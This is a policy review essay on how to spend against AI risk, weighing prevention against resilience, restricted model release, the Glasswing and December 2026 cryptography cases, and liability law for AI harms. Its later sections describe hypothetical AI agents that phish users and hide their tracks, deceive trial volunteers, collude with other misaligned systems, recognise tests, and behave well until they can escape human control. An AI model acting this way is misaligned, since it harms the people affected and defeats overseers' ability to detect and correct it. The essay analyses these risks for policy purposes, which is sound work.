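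In the August slides, Jones called it straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, or about a third of 1% of GDP. That spending would break even if it reduced the risk by about 1 in 34,000. In Jones's baseline, the first $100 billion reduces it by about 1 in 87,000, so the money would have to be roughly two and a half times as effective. It might be, since the most promising research projects presumably come first. The calculation also ignores lives outside the United States. But the case then depends on a judgement about research, which cannot be derived from the value of a statistical life.

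Break-even analysis is more reliable for smaller disasters, because there are comparable events to learn from. *Valuing and Assessing Prevention and Preparedness for Potential Artificial Intelligence Disasters*, a 2025 report by Jackson and David Frelinger, uses past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to sketch AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. RAND describes the report as exploring what must be true for the benefits of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs.

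Prevention and resilience break even under different conditions. Suppose an AI incident would cost $50 billion. A $1 billion prevention measure pays for itself if it lowers the probability of the incident by at least 2 percentage points. A $1 billion resilience measure that would halve the damage pays for itself if the incident has at least a 4% chance of happening.

Justifying the prevention measure requires an estimate of how much it changes the probability of an incident, which nobody can observe directly. The resilience measure can be justified by knowing roughly how likely the incident is and how much damage the measure would avoid, and engineers can often test how much damage it would avoid. Savings from other incidents may also cover part of the cost of resilience. If backup systems save $600 million in ordinary power cuts and software failures, they have to save only another $400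 million from AI incidents, so a 1.6% chance of the $50 billion incident would be enough.

These findings mean that a government can justify some resilience spending with weaker assumptions about AI than prevention requires, but they don't show that resilience is the better investment. Relying on weaker assumptions may appeal to officials who have to defend a budget. However, resilience measures whose benefits are easy to measure could crowd out preventive research whose benefits are larger but harder to demonstrate.

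### Comparing AI safety with preparation for other catastrophes

Two papers by David Denkenberger and colleagues compare the value of spending on AI safety with that of preparing for a global catastrophe. They measure value by the effect on humanity's long-term future, so an event matters mainly if civilisation might never recover from it.

Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *Long-Term Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Loss of Electricity/Industry Compared to Artificial General Intelligence Safety*, consider a world that loses most of its electricity, and therefore most of its industry. A solar storm, a high-altitude nuclear explosion or a coordinated cyberattack could cause this. Preparation would include plans for feeding people without modern machinery, for example by using animals to work farms and move goods. In *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for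 Global Catastrophes Compared to Artificial General Intelligence Safety* (2022), the same team considers a nuclear winter or another event that ruins harvests. Preparation here is research on foods that need little or no sunlight, such as mushrooms.

Both papers use Monte Carlo models, as Jones does. Each uncertain input has a range of possible values. The inputs include how likely the catastrophe is, how much it would damage humanity's long-term prospects, and how much of that damage preparation would avoid. A computer draws a value for each input, calculates whether money does more good when spent on preparation or on AI safety, and repeats this many times. The result is the percentage of draws in which preparation does more good.

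Each paper has two versions of the model. One version relied partly on a survey, which polled people at a conference on effective altruism (a movement that tries to do good as cost-effectively as possible) for the 2021 paper and researchers who study global catastrophes for the 2022 paper. In both papers, one of the authors supplied the inputs for the other version.

| | Version using a poll or survey | Version using one author's inputs |
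|---|---|---|
| Electricity and industry: next dollar at the time | Over 99% | 99% |
| Electricity and industry: 30 millionth dollar | 88% | 50% |
| Resilient foods: next dollar at the time | 99% | 99% |
| Resilient foods: 100 millionth dollar | 86% | 95% |

Preparation did best when little had been spent on it. By the 30 millionth dollar, the second version of the electricity model gave it only about even odds of being the better choice. Returns diminish here too, so the first few million dollars may be very well spent on a kind of resilience that almost nobody has funded, but this result is no reason to move billions.

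Denkenberger co-founded the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), a nonprofit that works on this kind of preparation and would benefit if donors acted on the results. This makes the inputs that came from one of the authors less persuasive. It doesn't make the papers wrong, and people who study a neglected problem are often the only ones who know enough to model it. The conference poll was more independent, but its respondents had no special knowledge of how well societies recover from losing their industry.

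Even if preparation has an 88% chance of doing more good than AI safety, it could still do less good on average. Suppose a dollar of preparation always achieves 2 units of good, while a dollar of AI safety achieves 1 unit in 88% of cases and 20 units in the other 12%. AI safety would then average about 3.3 units, so a funder who wants to do the most good on average would choose it. As in this example, the value of AI safety probably does depend on a small chance of a very large benefit.

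Even if every number were right, the papers would not settle how to divide a budget for AI risk. Sunless food is resilience against nuclear winter, so a funder who chooses it over AI safety is choosing which catastrophe to address. The question for AI risk is whether to prevent an AI disaster or prepare for it. Preparing for the loss of electricity is closer to that question, because an AI-assisted cyberattack might cause the loss. After models broke into AISI's hardest simulated network in 2026, a planner would probably estimate a higher chance of such an attack than people assumed in 2021, which would favour both preparing for it and preventing it.

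The comparison is also out of date. Both papers appeared before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, when AI safety was a much smaller field. Funding has grown since, so an additional dollar may now achieve less. But AI has advanced much faster than most people expected, which could make safety work more urgent and therefore more valuable. It isn't clear which effect is larger. The authors warned that uncertainty about the models should lower confidence in the results, since nobody can predict the long-term course of civilisation with much accuracy.

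### Asking experts to rank the measures

Without good data on cost-effectiveness, some researchers have asked experts which measures they think would work. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 76 experts about 27 measures from earlier research. The experts' fields included AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

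Three measures did best in the survey: reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, having outsiders audit a model before its release, and assessing a model's risks before its release. In each of the four risk areas, more than 60% of the experts agreed that these measures would be effective. Experts also chose them most often when asked to put together a combination of measures.

Audits and risk assessments are preventive, while incident reporting can support both prevention and resilience. But the survey's list consisted largely of things that AI companies do or that regulators can require of them. The survey can't show that experts prefer audits to backup generators if backup generators weren't on the list. Experts also rated measures on effectiveness and technical feasibility, and an effective, feasible measure can still cost far too much for what it achieves.

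The survey records what experts believed in 2024, and some later evidence is less favourable to audits. Anthropic's audits before release did not detect the severe misalignment behind its 2026 test incidents, and models have become better at recognising tests. The evidence for reporting is more favourable, since much of what other developers know about those incidents comes from the accounts that Anthropic and AISI published. Experts answering the same questions today might well rank reporting higher and audits lower, or they might want better audits.

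In a more recent study, *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) consulted 24 US experts on the most promising legal and policy measures for making AI catastrophes such as cyberattacks, bioweapon misuse and loss of control less probable. They used the Delphi method, in which experts typically answer the same questions more than once and see a summary of the group's answers in between. This can expose misunderstandings and bring opinions closer together, but agreement among 24 people who share the same limited evidence is not much more reliable than that evidence. Because the study aimed to lower the probability of a catastrophe, it is mainly about prevention, and a planner could not use it to decide whether to spend the next dollar on enforcing a safety law or on helping a hospital recover when the law has failed.

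## Should society restrict powerful models or prepare for their spread?

Nonproliferation means keeping most people and groups from getting dangerous AI capabilities by restricting models, chips or knowledge. It is a form of prevention aimed mainly at misuse. Most of its supporters and critics agree that advanced AI could help terrorists make a bioweapon or attack a power grid. They disagree about how long anyone could keep terrorists from getting that help, and about the downsides of trying.

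### The case for restriction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that AI often favours the attacker. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had limited expertise, released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. With an AI adviser, a similar group might produce a pathogen that spreads by itself, and a vaccine could take far longer to develop than the pathogen did. Power grids and water systems are also vulnerable, since their operators may leave a known software flaw unpatched for years because the system can never stop running or the company that wrote the software has closed.

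Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that society should let any technology with both civilian and military uses spread if it favours defenders, and restrict it if it favours attackers and could cause a catastrophe. If it favours attackers but the harm would stay local, they consider the choice debatable.

They propose three kinds of restriction:

- Compute security treats advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers need a licence that records where each chip goes, inspectors check that it is still there, and the chip can disable itself if it detects that it has crossed a border.
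- Information security protects research ideas and model weights, the parameters that anyone needs to run a model. It includes an international ban on publishing the weights of models that match expert virologists, because nobody can recall a published file.
- AI security covers models that the public can use. Developers add identity checks to the usual refusal training and filters, so that a real virologist can get help that a stranger cannot.

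The restrictions are meant to stop terrorist groups and small pariah states. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that US companies could keep their secrets from a superpower, since the attempt would take years and drive away many of their researchers. They propose deterrence between superpowers instead. They also prefer liability to government licences for AI models, because good safeguards change too quickly for most agencies to keep up.

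### Why restriction gets harder over time

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner accepts that AI misuse is a danger but argues that a strict and lasting nonproliferation regime would be ineffective and would damage freedom. Her argument depends on what the regime targets. A frontier target is whichever models are the most advanced at the time, while a fixed-capability target is a particular ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid.

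Training a frontier model costs more every year, so only a few organisations can afford it and a government can monitor them. But once somebody has achieved a given capability, the cost of matching it falls quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a dangerous capability first costs $100 million to train, and that the cost falls by two thirds each year. It would cost about $1.2 million after four years and about $15,000 after eight. The regulator would then have to monitor anyone with a good gaming computer, rather than a few data centres.

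Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until the traces in ordinary soil are enough. Inspectors would then have to monitor everyone with a large plot of land.

In a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2026) replied to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had defended "extraordinary" government restrictions on AI companies. They call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One discovery that makes training much cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be worse if society had neglected its other defences. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier.

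Kapoor and Narayanan argue that to widen that gap, a government would have to restrict open-weight models, and then even paid access to capable models that companies run on their own servers. Such rules would burden companies and users who had harmed nobody, to prevent harm that had not yet happened. They also expect demands for restriction to grow with each new technology, so they ask supporters to say in advance where they would stop.

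Hendrycks and colleagues propose several layers of restriction, so calling their approach "a single chokepoint" is a little unfair. But all the layers become weaker if a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model, because an attacker then no longer needs to train a model, steal one or get past a company's filters. Chip controls would still limit how many copies the attacker could run, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

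The critics' estimate of a few months also has a weakness, because it depends on a fairly small number of developers continuing to publish capable open models. If those developers agreed to hold back models with expert virology skills, the gap for that capability might be much longer, although falling costs would still close it eventually.

### What the critics would do instead

Toner, like Kapoor and Narayanan, wants governments to put most of their effort into resilience. She is not a specialist in cybersecurity or biosecurity, and offers her resilience measures only as a sketch.

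| | Against cyberattacks | Against biological attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Toner | Train infrastructure operators; build the newest AI abilities into defensive software before attackers get them; plan for recovery across the economy | Screen DNA orders; develop vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens; stockpile protective equipment; expand disease monitoring |
| Kapoor and Narayanan | Use AI to test the defences of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses; pay outside experts who find flaws, and not only in technology companies' products | Improve DNA screening; track dangerous materials; use AI to assess new compounds; have trusted experts try to make dangerous ones with AI, to find gaps |

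Most of these measures would be useful whether or not the attacker used AI. Kapoor and Narayanan cite fuzzers as a precedent in software security. These programs feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to make it fail, and they have long found flaws on a scale no human can match. Anyone can use fuzzers for free, and defenders have gained a lot from them because defenders have better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such transitions can be painful, as in the early years of the internet, when 15-year-olds could take down major websites.

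Governments have invested little in resilience despite its apparent usefulness, partly because its benefits are diffuse. Kapoor and Narayanan add a political reason, which is that resilience requires a legislature to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and many local bodies to act on what they learn. They think the US federal government is bad at this because, over decades, more and more people have gained the power to block decisions. By contrast, a single order from the president can be enough to restrict an AI company. Restrictions also feel fair because the burden falls on the companies that create the risk.

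This explanation is a problem for their own proposal, because if the government cannot organise resilience, a restriction it can enforce may be worth more than a better plan it never carries out. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge the appeal of restriction but would rather repair ordinary policymaking, since society will need it for later technologies too. That repair could easily take longer than the few months of delay they think restriction can provide.

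### What if there is no time to adapt?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagrees with Kapoor and Narayanan more deeply. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply to their earlier essay "AI as Normal Technology", which also recommended resilience over nonproliferation. The group expects AI systems to start improving themselves within two to ten years, in a loop that ends with abilities far beyond those of humans. Gradual adaptation might then be too slow.

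In the earlier essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that AI would spread slowly in high-stakes work because institutions are cautious. The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users determine how fast it spreads. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and says this happened mostly without their institutions' involvement. It considers AI companies, governments and armed forces the most important adopters, and these don't need approval from a hospital committee.

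The group also objects that resilience against misuse assumes the defender's AI systems are aligned with the defender. If the attacker's and defender's systems are both misaligned, the group writes, "there is no defense". In one of its scenarios, the United States and China each rely on a misaligned system for protection against the other, and the two systems make a deal with each other. The group compares the problem to espionage. However good the CIA's computer security is, the agency still has to worry about whether its employees are Russian spies. In a footnote, the group allows that defence might be possible if only some AI systems were misaligned.

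The two sides are closer on loss of control than they first appear. Toner says that the case for adaptation does not cover an AI takeover, and she doubts that adaptation would be enough if several new threats arrived within a few years. The AI Futures Project does not want to ban open models while leaving companies alone, because it expects the companies' own models to become dangerous long before open ones do. If so, the risk of losing control arises first at the frontier, where Toner thinks restrictions such as chip export controls can work.

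Toner suspects that much of the public argument comes from a misunderstanding. When pressed, many supporters of nonproliferation turn out to want a delay of a year or two and to worry at least as much about takeover as about terrorists. They talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable, and their listeners conclude that they want permanent surveillance.

### How the adaptation buffer works

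Toner's alternative makes restriction a way to buy time for resilience. An adaptation buffer is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability. It works in four steps:

1. A leading developer finds that its new model has a dangerous capability, or that its next one probably will.
2. The developer limits access while competitors and open-weight developers are still catching up.
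3. Defenders learn what attackers will soon be able to do and fix what they can, possibly with the help of the new model.
4. The capability becomes cheap and widely available, and attackers can use it against whatever is still unprotected.

Restricting access lengthens the buffer by delaying the fourth step, and better forecasting lengthens it by letting defenders start sooner. In early 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. Toner concluded that the buffer for that capability had already begun.

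A simple calculation shows how restriction and resilience depend on each other. Suppose attackers with a new AI capability would do $1 billion of damage a month if every system were vulnerable, and proportionally less as defenders fix systems. Suppose also that defenders fix a constant share of the still-vulnerable systems each month, both during the buffer and afterwards. The table gives the total damage after the capability spreads.

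| Length of buffer | Defenders fix 10% a month | Defenders fix 20% a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | $10.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 6 months | $5.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| 12 months | $2.8 billion | $0.3 billion |

If the buffer is six months and defenders work at the slower pace, doubling the buffer cuts the damage by about half. Doubling the pace cuts it by three quarters, because faster repairs keep helping after the capability has spread. An extra month of restriction cuts the remaining damage by 20% when defenders are quick, compared with 10% when they are slow. If defenders do nothing until the capability spreads, the buffer delays the damage but doesn't reduce it.

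The example favors defenders by assuming that fixing half the systems prevents half the damage. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an attacker needs to find only one flaw that defenders have overlooked. If a hospital has 20 serious flaws and a 90% chance of having fixed each one, the chance that it has fixed them all is only 12%. Repairs may therefore achieve little until they are nearly complete, which makes backups and other recovery measures more valuable.

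### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried something very similar on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) says Anthropic held the model back because it was so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare.

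Through *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, access to the model for defensive work. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

The partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic (2026) reported on 22 May that they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

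Repairs went much more slowly where volunteers maintained the software. Anthropic used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, and it flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical severity. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed the rating for 1,094. Anthropic had told maintainers about some 530 serious flaws, of which 75 had patches. The number is low partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But Anthropic acknowledged that maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down.

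This weakens the comparison with fuzzers, since AI can now find flaws faster than people can fix them. In the calculation above, the share of flaws fixed each month matters most, and a better tool for finding them does little to raise that share if nobody has time to write and install patches. Paying more maintainers might reduce the damage more than another month of restricted access. In the same update, Anthropic reported that customers using a public model on their own code had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which suggests repairs can be fast when the people who find a flaw also control the software.

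A patch helps only those who install it. Kapoor and Narayanan call Glasswing "important but insufficient" because schools, hospitals and small government agencies remain poorly defended. Many of these organizations benefit from updates to software that Glasswing's partners maintain, but the oldest control systems may never receive an update.

Glasswing also depended on one company's willingness to wait. The newsletter article *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* found "elements of a publicity stunt" in the restricted release and noted that Anthropic had little to lose as long as its model was ahead. Anthropic expected many companies to have similar models soon. By the start of September, OpenAI was preparing a broad release of its Astra model, although it had rated the model's cyber abilities as "critical". According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers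 ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI would at first limit the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers. It is encouraging that a competitor partly followed Anthropic's example, but a developer of open-weight models could not limit access in this way after publishing the weights.

The project is good evidence that a restricted release can lead to a lot of useful defensive work. But nobody knows how much of that work would have happened anyway, or how many attacks the delay prevented.

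### The December cryptography findings

The second case involved dangerous knowledge. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and did not publish their methods. They also decided to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

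Post-quantum cryptography consists of encryption and digital-signature methods designed to resist quantum computers, which could one day break many of today's methods. The new standards use different mathematics and do not have the weaknesses that the companies found. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) had urged operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up migration immediately. Eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, supported faster migration that day in a *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

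This is an adaptation buffer in which restriction and preparation began almost together. The restriction will probably not last, because if two companies found weaknesses separately, a third could too, and the statement warns that "American labs are not the only research labs". Withholding the methods makes sense only because organisations can use the time to prepare.

They also had a head start, because cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers and replacement methods already existed when AI revealed a different threat. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, reports that about 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption. In July, months before the announcement, Willison (2026) quoted a cryptographer's view that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking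 codes, because the world was already changing its encryption standards. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's preference for defences that work wherever the threat comes from.

However, the companies have not named the affected algorithms, so an organisation cannot tell which of its systems to replace first. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) quotes the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography could be at risk. These two methods protect most web traffic and online banking, so the advice is cautious but not much help in setting priorities. Secrecy also keeps outside cryptographers from checking the results, though Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is new and valid. In July, by contrast, Anthropic had published two attacks found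 with Mythos Preview, neither of which affected any system in use.

Not everyone is moving at the same speed. The British agency sees no immediate threat and has kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems. Some equipment will take even longer. The NSA warns that certain security functions built into hardware may be impossible to update, in which case the owner would have to replace the device. It also recommends buying systems with enough spare memory and processing power to change algorithms again, in case somebody later finds a weakness in the new standards.

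The buffer also cannot protect data that an adversary has already copied. According to the NSA, adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to read once they can. If a hospital sent a patient's genetic data over a connection with older encryption last year and an adversary copied it, changing the encryption in 2027 would not protect that copy. Keeping the method of attack secret would protect it until someone else discovered the method.

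### What would favour each side?

Warnings about the length of the buffer have become more urgent. In June 2026 the intelligence agencies of the United States and its closest allies said there were months, not years, left to prepare for AI-powered attacks, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) describes an open letter from August in which more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, gave a similar estimate. These estimates are expert judgements, and some of the companies sell the defences they recommend.

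A short buffer before powerful models spread is a reason to doubt that restriction can achieve much, but also a reason to doubt that defenders can get ready without it. How many months a particular restriction would add, and how much defenders would get done in that time, matter more. The case for restriction is strong if it adds a year and hospitals use that year to replace their oldest systems. If it adds three weeks and keeps security researchers from using the model, it may do more harm than good.

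The balance between attack and defence differs from one capability to another, even within one model. A browser maker can send a patch to most of its users within days, so wide access to a tool that finds browser flaws may soon favour defenders. Protecting people against a new pathogen is slower, because vaccines take time to make and distribute. That favours stricter limits on virology skills, although a would-be attacker also needs materials and laboratory skill, which gives defenders other places to intervene. Developers can respond to these differences by restricting particular abilities, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra, and leaving the rest of the model available.

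Reversibility usually favours restriction at first, because a developer can publish a model's weights later but cannot take them back once they are out. This is a good reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. The argument is weaker when restriction relies on government powers, which can also be hard to undo. Kapoor and Narayanan fear a permanent expansion of state control over research, though courts and officials eventually reversed one of their own examples, the US restrictions on encryption software.

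The choice also depends on whether society could recover from the harm. If the threat is ransomware, a few more months of restriction may not justify the burden on legitimate users. If the threat is an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI, even a restriction that is certain to fail eventually could be worthwhile, provided people use the delay to make the disaster less likely.

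## Who answers for harm while AI systems have no legal standing?

AI developers and users decide how careful to be, but much of the harm from carelessness falls on other people. Liability law can correct this by making those responsible pay the victims. An AI system can't pay anyone, because it owns nothing and nobody can sue it. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) found that wherever the law has settled the matter, AI systems count as objects and are property, like a car or a dog. A victim therefore has to claim against a person or company behind the system, such as the developer that trained it, the deployer that built it into a product, or the user who gave it a task.

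### One accident under three rules

In *The Case for AI Liability*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2025) gives a test case in which a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent works out that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities. It also covers its tracks, so a reasonably careful user would neither notice nor prevent the fraud.

Under negligence law, the victims must show that somebody failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss. The user wasn't careless, and if the developer did all the usual training and testing, the victims have to name a specific precaution that it skipped and that would have stopped the fraud. There may not be one. Weil expects courts to keep this inquiry narrow. When an SUV driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether the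 trip was worth the risk or whether the driver could have used a lighter car. A court would likewise ask whether the developer used established safety methods, but probably not whether it should have released such an agent at all.

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. Victims would have to show that the AI agent was defective, which is difficult when its behaviour came from training rather than from an instruction a programmer wrote. If they blame the design, US courts often want evidence that a safer design was feasible, so victims still have to identify a precaution the developer failed to take. Courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product.

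Strict liability makes the defendant pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. It already applies to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting or keeping a pet tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil argues that courts should treat frontier AI development the same way. The developer would then have to pay the phishing victims, which would give it a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, even one that no court would think to demand, such as delaying a release.

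One objection to strict liability is that it would discourage useful products. Weil replies that a developer whose product does more good than harm can make a profit after paying for the harm. This is true only if the developer can charge for most of the good, so the reply is weaker for an open-weight model that anyone can download for free.

SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, is narrower. It would make the developer liable if the agent did something that would be a civil wrong for a human, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the agent intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Some wrongs depend on intent, so the court would presume that the agent had the state of mind a human would have had in its place, unless the defendant showed otherwise. Under this rule, the phishing victims would probably win without having to identify a precaution the developer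 failed to take.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) treats liability as the main tool for governing AI because it doesn't require agreement on how dangerous AI is. Developers pay only if their systems cause harm. Weil is responding to three other scholars, who would use liability mostly to fill gaps until proper regulation exists. Their position is more convincing for disasters so large that no company could pay for them.

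### When the harm exceeds what the company can pay

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full amount it owes. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed how this weakens the incentive to be careful. Someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000, because they lose $30,000 either way.

Suppose an AI company is worth $50 billion and runs a 1% risk of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is $5 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected liability is $500 million. A safety measure that halved the risk would be worth $2.5 billion to society but only $250 million to the company. If the measure cost $400 million, the company would be better off financially without it.

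The company has even less incentive to limit the damage. Suppose it could build a way to quickly shut down every copy of its system, cutting the harm from $500 billion to $100 billion. That would save society $4 billion on average but save the company nothing, because $100 billion of liability would still bankrupt it. Liability gives the company some reason to invest in prevention, but no reason to limit a disaster unless it can bring the harm below $50 billion.

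Shavell found that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a court would regard the $400 million measure as reasonable care. Under strict liability, buying it reduces the company's expected liability by only $250 million, because the company still has to pay if the disaster happens, so it doesn't buy the measure. Under negligence, buying it removes the full $500 million of expected liability, so the company buys it. This favors negligence, whereas the phishing case favors strict liability. But negligence has this advantage only if courts know which precautions to demand, and often nobody knows which precautions frontier AI requires.

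### Would insurance or punitive damages help?

The company in this example would probably not choose to insure itself fully. A fair premium for $500 billion of cover would be $5 billion, and nine tenths of that would pay for losses that the company would otherwise leave to its victims. A government could make insurance compulsory. The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* summarises Weil's proposals, which include insurance requirements that grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. If full cover were compulsory, the company would have to pay the whole $5 billion, and would drop the project if it expected to earn less than that.

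Insurance also makes the company more careful if the insurer can see which safety measures it buys. If the insurer can see the $400 million measure, it can halve the premium, and the company saves $2.5 billion by buying the measure. If the insurer can't see it, the premium stays the same, and the company has no financial reason to buy even a $100 million measure that it would have bought without insurance. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell, 2005) confirms that compulsory insurance can improve or weaken care in this way, and adds that it may shut out companies with few assets.

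An insurer could easily check whether an AI company runs monitoring software on its agents, but would find it harder to know how seriously the company's researchers took a worrying test result. Insurers would also depend on tests of the models, which have become less reliable as models get better at recognising when they are being tested. Some disasters would cost more than any insurer could pay.

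For those uninsurable risks, Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial struggles to find volunteers, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. The company can afford to compensate them. But the incident shows that the system deceives people to reach its goals, which could have led to something far worse. A court would add damages for that larger risk to the ordinary compensation.

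The size of each punitive award would depend on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. To make the $50 billion company face the full expected harm, the awards would have to total $500 billion per expected catastrophe.

| Near misses per catastrophe | Punitive damages needed in each | Could the company pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $0.5 billion | Yes |
| 10 | $50 billion | Only with everything it owns |
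| 2 | $250 billion | No |

Weil accepts that punitive damages would probably not work for the most extreme risks if there were only about ten near misses per catastrophe. For human extinction, even a thousand near misses would be too few. The value of a statistical life implies that American lives alone are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so the company would have to pay $3.4 trillion for each near miss.

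There may also be no near misses if a misaligned system behaves well until it has a chance to escape human control. In an online discussion, Weil conceded that companies might get rid of the near misses without doing much about the catastrophic risk. Weil's answer is to award large punitive damages only when the precautions that would have prevented the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. Courts would need a good understanding of AI to judge that.

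Punitive damages could also discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found its 2026 test incidents by searching its own records, and a company that expected to pay billions for each near miss might search less thoroughly. Courts could reduce this effect by awarding much lower damages for incidents that the company itself reported.

None of this guarantees that victims will be compensated. In the $500 billion disaster, they would recover at most a tenth of their losses from the company. The United States addressed a similar problem in nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps plant operators' liability but makes it easier for victims to collect. Weil rejects a cap for AI because it would weaken the incentive to be careful. A government could instead pay victims quickly and then recover what it can from the company, which would help people rebuild without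 limiting the company's liability.

### Which system did it?

All these claims depend on the victim being able to find out whose AI system caused the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a user in 2030 who lets an AI assistant improve a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small open-source agents. Three months later, FBI agents arrive because the home internet has been connecting through a defence contractor's network. By then the small agents no longer exist, and the records show that the decision came from an agent that nobody will claim.

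Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin identification" for linking each AI agent's action to a responsible human or company, much as banks have to know who their customers are. Liability makes this harder in one way, because anyone who might have to pay has a reason to keep their agents untraceable. Liability can also be slow, even when the records are good. Anthropic discovered the January 2026 break-in seven months after it happened, and until then the victim could hardly have known whom to sue.

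Thick identification means sorting AI systems into lasting units with consistent goals, so that a penalty affects whatever made the decision. Arbel and colleagues compare the problem to a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame and Betty doesn't care about her, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If both twins only care that one of them succeeds, a court has to punish both. Similarly, deleting one copy of a model may achieve nothing if a thousand other copies are pursuing the same goal. Current law doesn't need thick identification, because it penalises only people and companies.

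To solve both problems, Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. Each of its official acts would need a digital certificate traceable to a registered owner. The AI managers would need the company's money and computing power to achieve their goals, so they would have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. A-corps that chose badly would run out of money. Arbel and colleagues expect this to produce, over time, stable units that courts could sensibly penalise.

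The certificate seems practical for contracts and payments, since a bank could refuse any transfer without one. But an agent could still send phishing emails without a certificate. Registration would help trace that kind of fraud only if agents needed it to get computing power, and Arbel and colleagues suggest legal requirements at such chokepoints. The idea that A-corps would organise themselves around consistent goals is a prediction about future AI systems, and nobody has tested it on real companies.

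### Duties without rights

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, want to prevent agents from breaking the law. They would require developers to design agents that refuse illegal actions even when their users want them, at least where the stakes are high. In the phishing case, such an agent would recognise the plan as fraud and look for a legal business. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the ordinary law of agency, which assumes that people acting on someone else's behalf still have to obey the law.

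The agent would be a "legal actor", meaning that it would have duties but not necessarily any rights. The law already separates the two for young children, who have rights but few duties. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that the main precedent for duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model. They defend giving AI agents duties by arguing that, although we blame the attacker after a stabbing, it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it could detect an attempted murder.

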